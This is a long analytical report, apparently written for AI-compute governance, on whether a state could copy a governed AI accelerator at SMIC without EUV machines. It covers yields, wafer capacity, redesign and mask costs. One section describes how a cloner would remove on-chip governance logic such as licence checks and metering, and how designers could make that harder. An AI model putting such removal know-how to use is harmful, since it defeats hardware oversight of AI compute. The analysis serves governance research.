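The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, while the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, including more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have more than 300 running.

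The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Even these cannot print parallel lines closer than about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. N+3 needs wires 32.5 nm apart, so SMIC has to multiply the lines after printing them.

To do this, engineers print temporary lines and coat their sides with a thin film. They then etch away the temporary lines and keep the film, which leaves two lines for every one they printed and brings the limit down to about 40 nm. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original and brings the limit down to about 20 nm.

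Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out these steps from a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. They infer that the chip's fins (thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors) start as lines printed 128 nm apart, and that doubling the number of lines twice reduces the spacing to 32 nm. The finest wires also need two rounds of doubling. In TSMC's comparable N6 process, which uses EUV machines for some layers, the finest wires are about 40 nm apart and need only one round.

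Every round of patterning adds coating and etching steps, and SMIC needs more masks to cut the continuous lines into separate wires. Each mask must align with the layers below to within a few nanometres, and small errors accumulate. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* warns that yield in the wiring layers can collapse once the errors exceed what the design tolerates.

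The extra steps also take time. JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for its 7 nm-class processes. Repeated patterning cannot explain the whole difference, because TSMC's first 7 nm process also used only DUV machines. SMIC may have too few of the best machines, or a less automated factory. The delay means SMIC's engineers wait about twice as long as TSMC's to see whether a change has worked.

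### Export controls and China's own machines

As of mid-2026, US controls on chipmaking equipment had not changed substantially since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* They bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. China also continued to import immersion lithography machines, about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. In that article, Nick Brown, who wants to end those sales, argues that if imports continue at this rate, China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

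The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to all of China. It would also stop companies from servicing machines that SMIC and four other named firms already own. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States tried to impose its own on their companies.

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November as a breach of its sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The article estimates that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. If that is right, a ban on servicing would hurt a cloning project sooner than a ban on sales would, because servicing affects the machines SMIC already has. Critics of the bill say Chinese engineers could take the scanners apart and learn to maintain or copy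 them.

China has also begun to make immersion machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Twenty is less than a quarter of the number China has imported annually in recent years, and a person familiar with the project told Reuters that the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

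The EUV programme is further behind. Drawing on Reuters' reporting, Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

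In October 2026 another Chinese company, Landau Flint, exhibited a prototype EUV light source, one of the three main parts of an EUV lithography machine. Its staff said series production was three to five years away, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company lists one model's power at just over 15 watts, but commercial machines need hundreds. The same month Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)).

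Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expects no usable Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, so anyone planning to clone a chip in the next few years has to plan for DUV. But if governed accelerators become widespread only between 2032 and 2034, as the estimate in Ansari's paper implies, SMIC might have some EUV machines by then. The chips it would need to copy would also be more advanced, since TSMC plans to be making 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029.

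### How dense N+3 is

SMIC publishes almost nothing about its advanced processes, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones and cut up the chips. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that the Kirin 9030 was made with N+3, a new process that extends SMIC's 7 nm-class N+2. TechInsights found a meaningful gain in density but judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. It also expected serious yield problems because SMIC used DUV patterning to pack the wires so closely. TechInsights sells the detailed measurements to subscribers.

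Ahmad and Wagner found that the spacing between transistor gates and the height of the standard circuit cells each shrank by about 9.5% from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3. Together these changes make N+3 about 22% denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | Calculated back from the shrinkage to N+3 |
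| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown |
| TSMC N5 | About 138 | Ahmad and Wagner's comparison |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 163.6 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

The density gap depends on which chip a state wants to clone. N+3 is about 18% less dense than the N5 family, which includes the H100's process. It is half as dense as N3P, which TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei to move its accelerators to N+4 in late 2028. SMIC would then match the density of the H100's process about six years after the H100 went on sale. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be harder to achieve than N+3 was.

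Huawei's figure for its 2025 phone chip is higher, at 155 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei probably counts differently, since its targets for 2030 and 2031 exceed SemiAnalysis's versions by almost the same proportion, about 36%. Those later targets also rely on LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for bonding one layer of logic on top of another, and Huawei counts the transistors in both layers. Stacking saves space in the package, but each layer still uses wafer area, so it does not increase the number of transistors SMIC can make from a wafer.

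All these densities are for ideal logic, which is denser than a whole chip. Ahmad and Wagner's measure is a weighted average of two standard circuits, a simple gate and a one-bit storage cell. Real chips also contain memory, wiring gaps and analog circuits that take up more room. The H100 averages 98 million transistors per square millimetre on a process that can reach about 138 million. Dividing the H100's 80 billion transistors by N+3's 113 million per square millimetre would wrongly give a die smaller than the original, even though a design redrawn for a less dense process gets larger.

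Density also does not show how fast a chip runs or how much power it uses. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Much of that difference comes from Apple's design, so the comparison exaggerates SMIC's disadvantage. But the Kirin appears to use only one family of circuit cells, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 also offers larger cells with three fins, which drive more current, and designers use them where timing is tight. An accelerator made on N+3 would probably run more slowly or use more power than the same design made at TSMC.

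### Yield on a large die

Large dies are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. If defects fall at random, the simplest formula for the share of dies that escape them is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where Y is the yield, A is the die's area and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A die with an average of one such defect would have a yield of 37%, and one with an average of two would have a yield of 14%.

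Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, an earlier Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm² (1.37 cm²), to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of these chips work, then exp(−1.37·D) = 0.70, where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, so D is about 0.26. An 800 mm² die on the same process would average 2.1 fatal defects, for a yield of exp(−2.1), or about 12%. Roughly 64 such dies fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, and about eight of them would work.

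Epoch assumed the phone chip's 70% yield, and the result is very sensitive to it. The large die's yield would be 54% if the phone chip's were 90%, and below 2% if it were 50%. The Kirin 9020 is made on N+2, and the tighter patterning of N+3 may well produce more defects. However, real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts.

Accelerator designers can also make many faulty dies usable by including spare blocks. The H100's die has 144 copies of its main processing block, and Nvidia sells the chip with at most 132 switched on. Factory tests find the bad blocks, and fuses disable them. Suppose these blocks cover half of an 800 mm² die that has two defects on average. Twelve spares would nearly always be enough, so only defects in the other half would ruin the chip. The yield would rise from 12% to about 35%, the same as for a die half the size with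 no spares. Each wafer would then supply about 22 working dies.

A cloner could accept chips with even fewer working blocks, but in this example it would gain almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining losses come from circuits that have no spares. Spares do not help when a whole die is too slow or leaks too much current. The cloner would also need test patterns to find the bad blocks.

Another option is to build the processor from several smaller dies, as Huawei does in its latest accelerators. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes this as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes. An exact copy has to keep the original die size, so splitting up the processor would mean re-implementing it, which takes more design work.

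SMIC's real yields are not public. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that industry sources told the Financial Times that yields were below a third for 5 nm and 7 nm chips, but it does not give the size of the chips. A yield of one third would imply about 27% on an 800 mm² die if it came from a 665 mm² accelerator die without spares, but about 0.2% if it came from a 140 mm² phone chip. The phone-chip reading seems implausible, because SMIC supplies Huawei with large accelerator dies in quantity.

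### How many advanced wafers China makes

Published estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by at least a factor of two. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported in early 2026 that the country produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. One of its sources described a further goal of adding 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* lists these figures alongside estimates from SemiAnalysis and the bank UBS.

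| Estimate | Wafers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, early 2026 | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 | China's output of chips that perform at a 7 nm or 5 nm level |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | Projected capacity of SMIC's advanced lines |
| UBS | 30,000 to 50,000 a month | China's capacity at 28 nm, 22 nm and everything finer |

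Nikkei's article does not specify whether its figures are monthly or annual. Tom's Hardware takes them as monthly, which makes more sense. At a 70% yield, 20,000 wafers would supply about six million phone processors, too few for a full year because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones annually as well as accelerators.

Nikkei and SemiAnalysis disagree partly because Nikkei's sources were describing how many wafers factories produce, while SemiAnalysis was projecting how many SMIC's lines could handle. Installed machines do not always form a working line. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in 2026 that some key equipment the company had bought might not go into production that year because it had not yet been able to buy the tools that go with it. SemiAnalysis's "advanced" lines may also include processes older than 7 nm.

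The UBS estimate supports the lower figure. It covers many more types of chip than SemiAnalysis's but is no larger, so the 7 nm-class capacity within it should be well below 45,000 wafers a month. Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 is the safer basis for planning in early 2026, with SemiAnalysis's projections as an upper bound.

Forecasts of finished dies vary even more. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei could get more than five million accelerator dies in the last quarter of 2026 alone, using half of SMIC's advanced output at a yield below 50%. But those assumptions give at most about 3.6 million, because half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 a quarter, each wafer holds about 80 dies of that size, and fewer than half would work. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in the whole of 2026.

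Even the lower estimates of wafer capacity would probably be enough to make a clone. If China gave the project a tenth of 20,000 wafers a month, it would have 24,000 wafers a year. At eight to 22 working dies per wafer, that is about 190,000 to 530,000 logic dies, enough for several very large data centres if the makers could obtain enough memory and packaging. A larger die or a worse yield would reduce this number, but wafer supply alone would probably not stop a project that the government put first.

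### Hua Hong, and competition for SMIC's lines

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is the most likely source of additional wafers. It used to make only older types of chip. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments have pushed it into advanced production, and Huawei has given it technical help. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong and its sister company Huali at the government's direction. Hua Hong finished buying Huali in the third quarter of 2026 (Feng 2026, *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*).

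Hua Hong was not yet mass-producing 7 nm-class chips in August 2026. If it succeeds, two companies could make a clone designed for N+3, though Hua Hong would first have to get a difficult process of its own working. Two smaller firms linked to Huawei are also preparing advanced production, and one of them, PengXinWei, runs pilot lines for Huawei.

For now, a clone would have to compete for manufacturing capacity at SMIC. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Government officials help decide how much each company gets, and Nikkei's sources said that Huawei comes first, followed by the accelerator designer Cambricon and then Alibaba's chip division. The state could give a clone priority, but that would leave less capacity for those companies.

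SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 97.3% in the third (The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). These company-wide figures are a poor guide to the advanced lines. SMIC's total capacity equalled 1.116 million 200 mm wafers a month (聯合新聞網's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*). A 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 of those, so 20,000 advanced wafers a month would be 4% of the total and 60,000 would be 12%. Most of the growth in 2026 came from simpler parts, such as power-management chips for data centres.

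The price increases SMIC announced during 2026 also apply mostly to older chips. Its advanced wafers already cost 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, according to the Financial Times' sources. If SMIC's yield on a given die is one third and TSMC's is 80%, each working die from SMIC costs about three and a half times as much. A government that wanted ungoverned chips badly enough might pay that, but the wafer shortage would be harder to overcome. Zhao said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage starting in 2027 and lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

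## Redesigning the chip for a less advanced process

A layout drawn for TSMC's 5 nm-class process would not work at SMIC, so a state that had stolen the H100's complete design would still have to re-implement it. The re-implemented chip would cover about 1,000 mm² on SMIC's N+3 process, which is too large for a single die.

### Why an exact copy would fail

TSMC's N5 and SMIC's N+3 differ in nearly every dimension that a chip's layout sets. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives N5 measurements from electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone processor, and Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 in the Kirin 9030. The H100 uses a variant of N5, so its dimensions may differ slightly.

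| Dimension | TSMC N5 | SMIC N+3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor gates | 51 nm | 57 nm | 1.12 |
| Height of a standard cell | 210 nm | 228 nm | 1.09 |
| Spacing of fins | 28 nm | About 32 nm | 1.14 |
| Spacing of the finest wires, inside cells | 28 nm | 32.5 nm | 1.16 |
| Spacing of the wires that run between cells | 35 nm | 40 nm | 1.14 |

Engineers could not simply enlarge the layout, because each dimension would need a different scaling factor. If they scaled everything by 1.16 to suit the finest wires, the die would grow by 35% to about 1,100 mm², and other features would end up in the wrong places. SMIC forms its fins from a single grid of lines, about 32 nm apart, that covers the whole die. The enlarged layout would place fins 32.5 nm apart, so after about 30 fins, a fin in the layout would fall midway between two lines of the grid.

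A foundry can plan a new process so that it can shrink its older layouts to fit. *Apple's A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC* (Smith, 2015) explained that rival foundries' processes match only if the companies develop them to a common specification. SMIC and TSMC have no such arrangement.

SMIC could try to match N5 on its own, since repeated patterning can in principle produce lines 28 nm apart without EUV light. But TSMC uses EUV on more than ten layers of N5, according to the chip analyst James, and on a typical wiring layer one EUV mask replaces five DUV masks. SMIC would have to work out a new combination of masks for each of those layers and then get the whole sequence to produce enough working chips, which amounts to developing another process. Waiting for N+4 would not make an exact copy possible either. Ahmad and Wagner project that it could equal N5's density, but with different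 dimensions, with gates 54 nm apart and cells 198 nm high.

Even if every shape were printed perfectly, the chip would behave differently. A transistor's speed and leakage depend on materials and processing steps that the layout does not record. Signals inside a processor have to arrive within narrow windows of time, so a copy with every connection right could still give wrong answers. A transistor's behaviour also depends on what is next to it. N+3 saves space by leaving only a single narrow break between neighbouring cells, which changes the electrical characteristics of the transistors beside the break. Designers allow for such effects with the models in the PDK, but SMIC's PDK describes SMIC's transistors, so designers could not use it to predict how TSMC's layout was meant to behave.

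Designs for older chips come closer to fitting SMIC's N+3 process, but they still don't fit. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, the dense cells of TSMC's first 7 nm process have gates 57 nm apart and are 240 nm high. The gate spacing is the same as N+3's, but the cells are 12 nm taller.

### From source code to a new layout

Engineers with the complete RTL, its test environment and SMIC's PDK would begin with synthesis, in which software translates the RTL into a netlist made of SMIC's standard cells. These are ready-made logic gates and storage elements, all the same height so that they fit together in rows.

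The choice of cells affects both area and speed. TSMC's 7 nm process offers dense cells, with about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, and larger cells, with about 65 million, that deliver 10–13% more current. Ahmad and Wagner found only dense cells in the Kirin 9030, so the team might have no faster ones for the signals that limit clock speed. If so, it would have to use several dense cells in parallel or accept a lower clock speed.

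Design software is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. American companies, mainly Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market, and the United States restricted their tools for advanced chips in 2022. Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist, could not use them. Ahmad and Wagner describe how Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built their own tools. Huawei has since shipped several phone processors made on SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes.

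Synthesis does not produce the on-chip memories. An accelerator has many small blocks of SRAM, a fast type of memory that usually stores each bit in six transistors. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest SRAM cell covers 0.026 square micrometres. The figure for N5 is 0.021, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update*, so the memory cells would grow by about 24%. The circuits that read and write the cells also take up space, and in the Kirin 9030 the large caches reach only 62–66% of the density that the cells alone would allow.

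The replacement memories must also return data on time. If one takes an extra clock cycle, engineers must change the RTL wherever the rest of the chip needs the data sooner.

The team also needs new analogue circuits for the HBM interface, the high-speed links and the clock generators, and would probably build small test chips to measure how they behave. Huawei should already have such circuits, since Epoch AI reports that its Ascend 950 is made on N+3, and the government could press it to share them. But the 950 uses custom memory, so its memory interface might not work with the memory controller in the H100's RTL.

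Once the team knows how large each block will be, it draws a floorplan of the die. The HBM interfaces have to sit at the edges, next to the memory stacks, and the processing blocks should be near the caches that supply them. The team could not simply copy the arrangement from the stolen layout, because logic, memory and analogue circuits all grow by different amounts in the move to the older process.

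Software then places the cells and draws the wires, and the engineers start on timing closure, which means making every signal arrive on time. At 1.5 GHz, a signal has two-thirds of a nanosecond to get from one storage element to the next. N5 is 21% denser than N+3, and if a block's area grows by that much, its wires become about 10% longer. The delay along a plain wire rises with the square of its length, so the delay increases by about 21%.

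Engineers can fix a late signal in several ways. They can add buffers, which are extra gates that strengthen the signal but take up area and power. They can spread the work over two clock cycles, which means changing the RTL and often other circuits that depend on the result. Or they can lower the clock speed of the whole chip. Each repair moves nearby cells and can delay signals that used to be on time, so the team has to check and repair the timing many times.

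Power is the last big problem. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. If the redesigned chip needed 10% more voltage to match the original's clock speed, it would use 21% more power for switching, and its longer wires and extra buffers would add to that. The engineers would have to redesign the power wiring so that the voltage did not sag when thousands of arithmetic units switched at once. A state with plenty of electricity could tolerate an inefficient chip, but it would still have to remove the heat from the package.

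### Leaving out the governance logic

Deleting the governance logic from the RTL would save very little space. The scattered-block licensing scheme, for example, would take up only about 4 mm² of the H100's die. Omitting a FlexHEG might save even less, because its guarantee processor is a separate chip.

Most of the work would come from the circuits that depend on the governance logic. In many modern processors, a small management processor starts first. It checks the firmware, sets up the clocks and memory, and then lets the rest of the chip start. SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia's Falcon as handling both control and security. If the designers of a governed accelerator built licence checks into a circuit like this, a team that deleted the whole circuit would have to design a substitute for its ordinary functions before the chip could start.

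Power management could present the same difficulty. A licensing mechanism that slows a chip down might well act through the circuits that already lower its clock when it overheats. On-chip metering might share counters with the tools that engineers use to measure performance. The team would have to remove the controls while keeping the ordinary functions, and confirm that no remaining circuit depended on a signal from a deleted one. It might also want to keep some of the security features, because a government running a large data centre has its own reasons to make sure that its accelerators start only with approved firmware.

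With complete RTL, all this would probably add only modestly to the cost of the port, because the team would have to rerun most of the tests anyway after replacing the memories and analogue circuits. It would be much harder with only an unlabelled netlist, because engineers could remove a gate that looked like part of a licence check and cause a fault that appeared only in rare conditions.

Chip designers could make the governance logic harder to remove by integrating it more deeply with the chip's ordinary functions. This would also make the chip harder for them to verify before selling it.

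### Four redesigned chips

Companies have redesigned processors for another manufacturing process several times, and four cases give a rough idea of the penalties.

| Chip | Processes | Die area | Speed and power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A9 | Samsung 14 nm and TSMC 16 nm | 96 mm² and 104.5 mm² | No clear difference established | Both versions at launch in 2015 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | Samsung 4 nm, then TSMC 4 nm | No figures | Clocks 7–12% higher; up to 30% less power at the same clock | Announced about 5 months apart |
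| Intel Rocket Lake | Processor core moved from Intel 10 nm to 14 nm | 276 mm² with 8 cores; its 14 nm predecessor had 10 cores on 206 mm² | Faster per clock than its predecessor, but with high peak power | About 18 months after the 10 nm original |
| Huawei Kirin 9000 and 9000S | TSMC 5 nm, then SMIC N+2 | 105 mm² and 107 mm² | Slightly faster processor cores, much slower graphics | 2020 and 2023 |

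Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, its 2015 iPhone processor. Apple could reuse the architecture, as a cloner would, but it had to draw a separate layout for each company's process, even though the two processes were similar. AnandTech's *Dual Sourcing A9* reported that this nearly doubled the cost of tape-out and of bring-up, which is the work of getting the first chips running and tuning their yield and speed. TSMC's version was about 9% larger.

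Qualcomm moved its Snapdragon phone processor from Samsung to TSMC because Samsung's 4 nm process had turned out badly. Smith (2022), in *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1*, found no material change to the chip's configuration, so the improvement came almost entirely from the new process and layout. Qualcomm claimed 30% better efficiency at the same clock speed and a 15% power saving in typical use. If the first figure means 30% less power, moving back would increase power by 43%. These are the company's own numbers, and the gap between TSMC and SMIC could be larger or smaller than the gap between TSMC and Samsung. The redesign took longer than the five months between the two chips' announcements, since Qualcomm would have started well before it announced the second chip.

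Intel's Rocket Lake is the clearest case of a chip design being moved to an older process. Intel designed a new processor core, Sunny Cove, for its 10 nm process, but that process could not reach the clock speeds desktop computers needed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Core i9-11900K and Core i5-11600K Review*, it reached only 4.1 GHz at first. Intel therefore rebuilt the core on its well-refined 14 nm process. Cutress (2021), in *Intel Rocket Lake (14nm) Review*, explains that the engineers had to redo the signalling and data paths, and that adapting the floorplan required more transistors and buffers.

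The finished die was a third larger than its predecessor's, although Intel had cut the cores from ten to eight. This comparison overstates the penalty of moving to the less advanced process, because the new cores did more work per clock cycle and the graphics were more powerful. Cutress still concluded that this kind of redesign "doesn't really work" commercially when the designers had planned for only one process.

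Rocket Lake gained clock speed because Intel had been improving its 14 nm process for years. N+3 is new, so a port to it would not get the same benefit. However, Rocket Lake's die grew by much less than Intel's stated 2.7-fold difference in peak density between 10 nm and 14 nm implied, because fast processors do not use the densest transistors on either process.

Huawei's phone chips are the only one of the four cases to involve SMIC. Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and returned in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which had new processor cores and graphics of Huawei's own design, so it was not a straight port of the TSMC-made Kirin 9000. TechInsights measured its die as only 2% larger than the older chip's. SMIC's N+2 process is about a third less dense than TSMC's N5, so Huawei must have fitted fewer transistors into a similar area. Ahmad and Wagner found that it had removed one of the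 chip's three AI cores, probably to save area. PhoneArena's *Huawei's 2020 Kirin 9000 outperforms the new Kirin 9000s in head-to-head battle* reports benchmarks in which the older chip was better overall. The three-year gap may be due more to the time SMIC took to develop its process than to Huawei's design work.

Apple, Qualcomm and Intel had the engineers who designed the originals, all the files, and the manufacturer's cooperation. A team working from a stolen design would have only the manufacturer's cooperation. All four chips were also much smaller than an H100. The nearest precedent in size is Huawei's Ascend 910B, whose die was 665 mm² at TSMC and probably closer to 700 mm² at SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware.

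### An H100 on N+3

The H100's average of 98 million transistors per square millimetre is 71% of N5's peak density. If a port reached the same percentage of N+3's peak, it would average 81 million per square millimetre and need about 990 mm². The calculation reduces to

new area = old area × (old peak density ÷ new peak density)

which gives 814 × (137.6 ÷ 113.4) ≈ 988 mm². The reticle limit is about 858 mm².

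Changing the assumptions alters the size, but on N+3 the chip stays above the limit in each of these cases:

| Assumption | Area of the port |
|---|---|
| Same percentage of peak density as the original | 990 mm² |
| Nvidia's variant of N5 is 5% denser than N5 itself | 1,040 mm² |
| Logic covers 60% of the die, memory 20% and analogue circuits 20%, and the analogue circuits do not grow | 960 mm² |
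| Extra buffers and looser wiring add 10% | 1,090 mm² |
| The port reaches 60% of peak density | 1,180 mm² |
| The port reaches 80% of peak density | 880 mm² |
| SMIC makes it on N+4, at the projected density | 810 mm² |

To fit an unmodified H100 into one N+3 die, the team would have to reach 82% of peak density. It might come close by using only dense cells, but the chip would be slower. Otherwise, it would have to make the design smaller or split it across multiple dies.

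Shrinking the enlarged die to a size that can be made would mean removing about 130 mm². If the 144 processing blocks cover half of the enlarged die, or 3.4 mm² each, the team would have to remove 38 of them, leaving 106. If it kept 12 as spares, as Nvidia does, 94 would be in use, compared with 132 in the H100. At the same clock speed, the clone would deliver about 71% of the H100's throughput. Its die would also be as large as a die can be, which is the worst case for yield.

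Dividing the design into two dies of about 500 mm² would keep all the blocks. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 27% of dies that size would have no fatal defect, compared with 12% of 800 mm² dies. But signals that cross the middle of the original chip would have to pass between the two dies. The engineers would need to design a fast link, give it space on both dies, and rework the caches and internal network to allow for the delay it adds. Nvidia did this work for Blackwell, but the H100's RTL would not include it.

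Experts disagree about whether N+3 is suitable for accelerators. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that it was not, because yields would be too low on dies much larger than a phone chip's. But Epoch AI reports that Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, with two dies of about 400 mm² each. This favours the two-die version of the clone, although its dies would be about a quarter larger than Huawei's.

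Higher power draw could reduce the clone's performance further. If moving to N+3 raised power by 43%, as the Snapdragon move would in reverse, a chip with all the H100's blocks would draw 1,000 watts instead of 700 at the same speed. To get back to 700 watts, the owner would have to lower the clock by 30% if the voltage stayed the same, or by about 11% if the voltage could fall in proportion to the clock. The two-die clone would then deliver between 70% and 89% of the H100's throughput.

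### Later chips

No accelerator with strong governance logic exists yet, so a state would be more likely to copy a later chip than the H100. Nvidia's Rubin is made on TSMC's N3P process, which has about twice the density of N+3. An accelerator with two 800 mm² dies on N3P would need about 3,160 mm² on N+3. That would take at least four dies at the reticle limit, or seven of about 450 mm².

This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that everything on the chip shrank equally when TSMC moved from N5 to N3P. Ahmad and Wagner point out that SRAM cells have hardly shrunk in TSMC's latest processes. Suppose again that logic covers 60% of the original chip, and memory and analogue circuits cover 20% each. If the memory grows by 24% and the analogue circuits by 20%, the redesigned chip would need about 2,680 mm². The simple calculation gives 2,600 mm² on N+4 and 2,190 mm² on the still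 more speculative N+5. Even then, each original die would become too large to print in one piece.

The team could instead keep two 800 mm² dies and discard about half the circuits. It would have to decide which half to keep, rebalance the caches and links to suit the remaining circuits, and test a design that Nvidia never built.

The difference could widen again in 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to stack two layers of logic made on a 1.6 nm-class process. This would provide more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of the package, compared with 137 million for a single layer on N+4. A team that could not stack logic would need about 2,900 mm² of N+4 silicon to replace a stack with a footprint of 800 mm². Huawei also plans to stack logic, but its first accelerator to do so is not due until 2030.

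## Masks, validation and respins: the cost and the calendar

A state with an accelerator's complete RTL could probably develop a clone for SMIC's N+3 process for $270–570 million. The first production chips would appear roughly four to six years after work began. A government could easily fund this, but it would find the schedule much harder to shorten.

### What people mean by the cost of a chip

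Published costs for "a chip" vary enormously, partly because people use the same words for different bills.

| Bill | What it pays for | Approximate size, 7 nm to 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Mask set | The plates for every layer of one die | $10–40 million |
| Tape-out | The mask set and the first test wafers | A few million dollars more than the masks |
| Metal-only respin | New masks for some wiring layers, and more test wafers | A fraction of a tape-out |
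| Full respin | New masks for most or all layers, and more test wafers | Close to the first tape-out |
| Design programme | Engineers, tools, licences, testing and software | $50 million to more than $500 million |

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi paid $20 million for the tape-out of its 3 nm phone processor, according to *Lei Jun's ten-year bet* by Liang and Chen. In 2021 and 2022, its executives debated investing up to 60 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in the whole chip programme, about 420 times as much.

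Reports sometimes mislabel chip costs. In *Apple's Tape-Out Costs Alone For The New M3*, Sohail relays an analyst's estimate that Apple spent $1 billion taping out three 3 nm processors. Three tape-outs at Xiaomi's price would cost $60 million, so the analyst must have included most of the design work too. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) gives $725 million as the cost of bringing TSMC's 2 nm process from research to mass production. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) had already published the same figure for designing a single 2 nm chip, so someone probably confused the two.

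### Masks for a process without EUV

Mask prices rise steeply as features shrink. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (SemiAnalysis, 2022) puts a mask set at more than $1 million for 28 nm, more than $10 million for 7 nm and up to about $40 million for 3 nm. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) gives "tens of millions" for a current advanced set. Xiaomi's bill suggests that $40 million is now too high for 3 nm. Prices for 5 nm are harder to find, but a set should cost between the 7 nm and 3 nm prices, perhaps $15–30 million.

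N+3 needs an unusually large number of masks because SMIC has no EUV machines. It needs masks to cut doubled lines into separate wires, and extra masks for the small holes that connect one layer to the next, because doubling doesn't work for holes. If two holes are too close together to print in one DUV exposure, the foundry has to put them on different masks and print them in turn.

Mask makers surveyed in 2016 and 2017 reported an average of 25 masks per set for chips at 130 nm and above, and 76 for chips at 7–10 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some sets exceeded 100 masks before EUV reduced the number.

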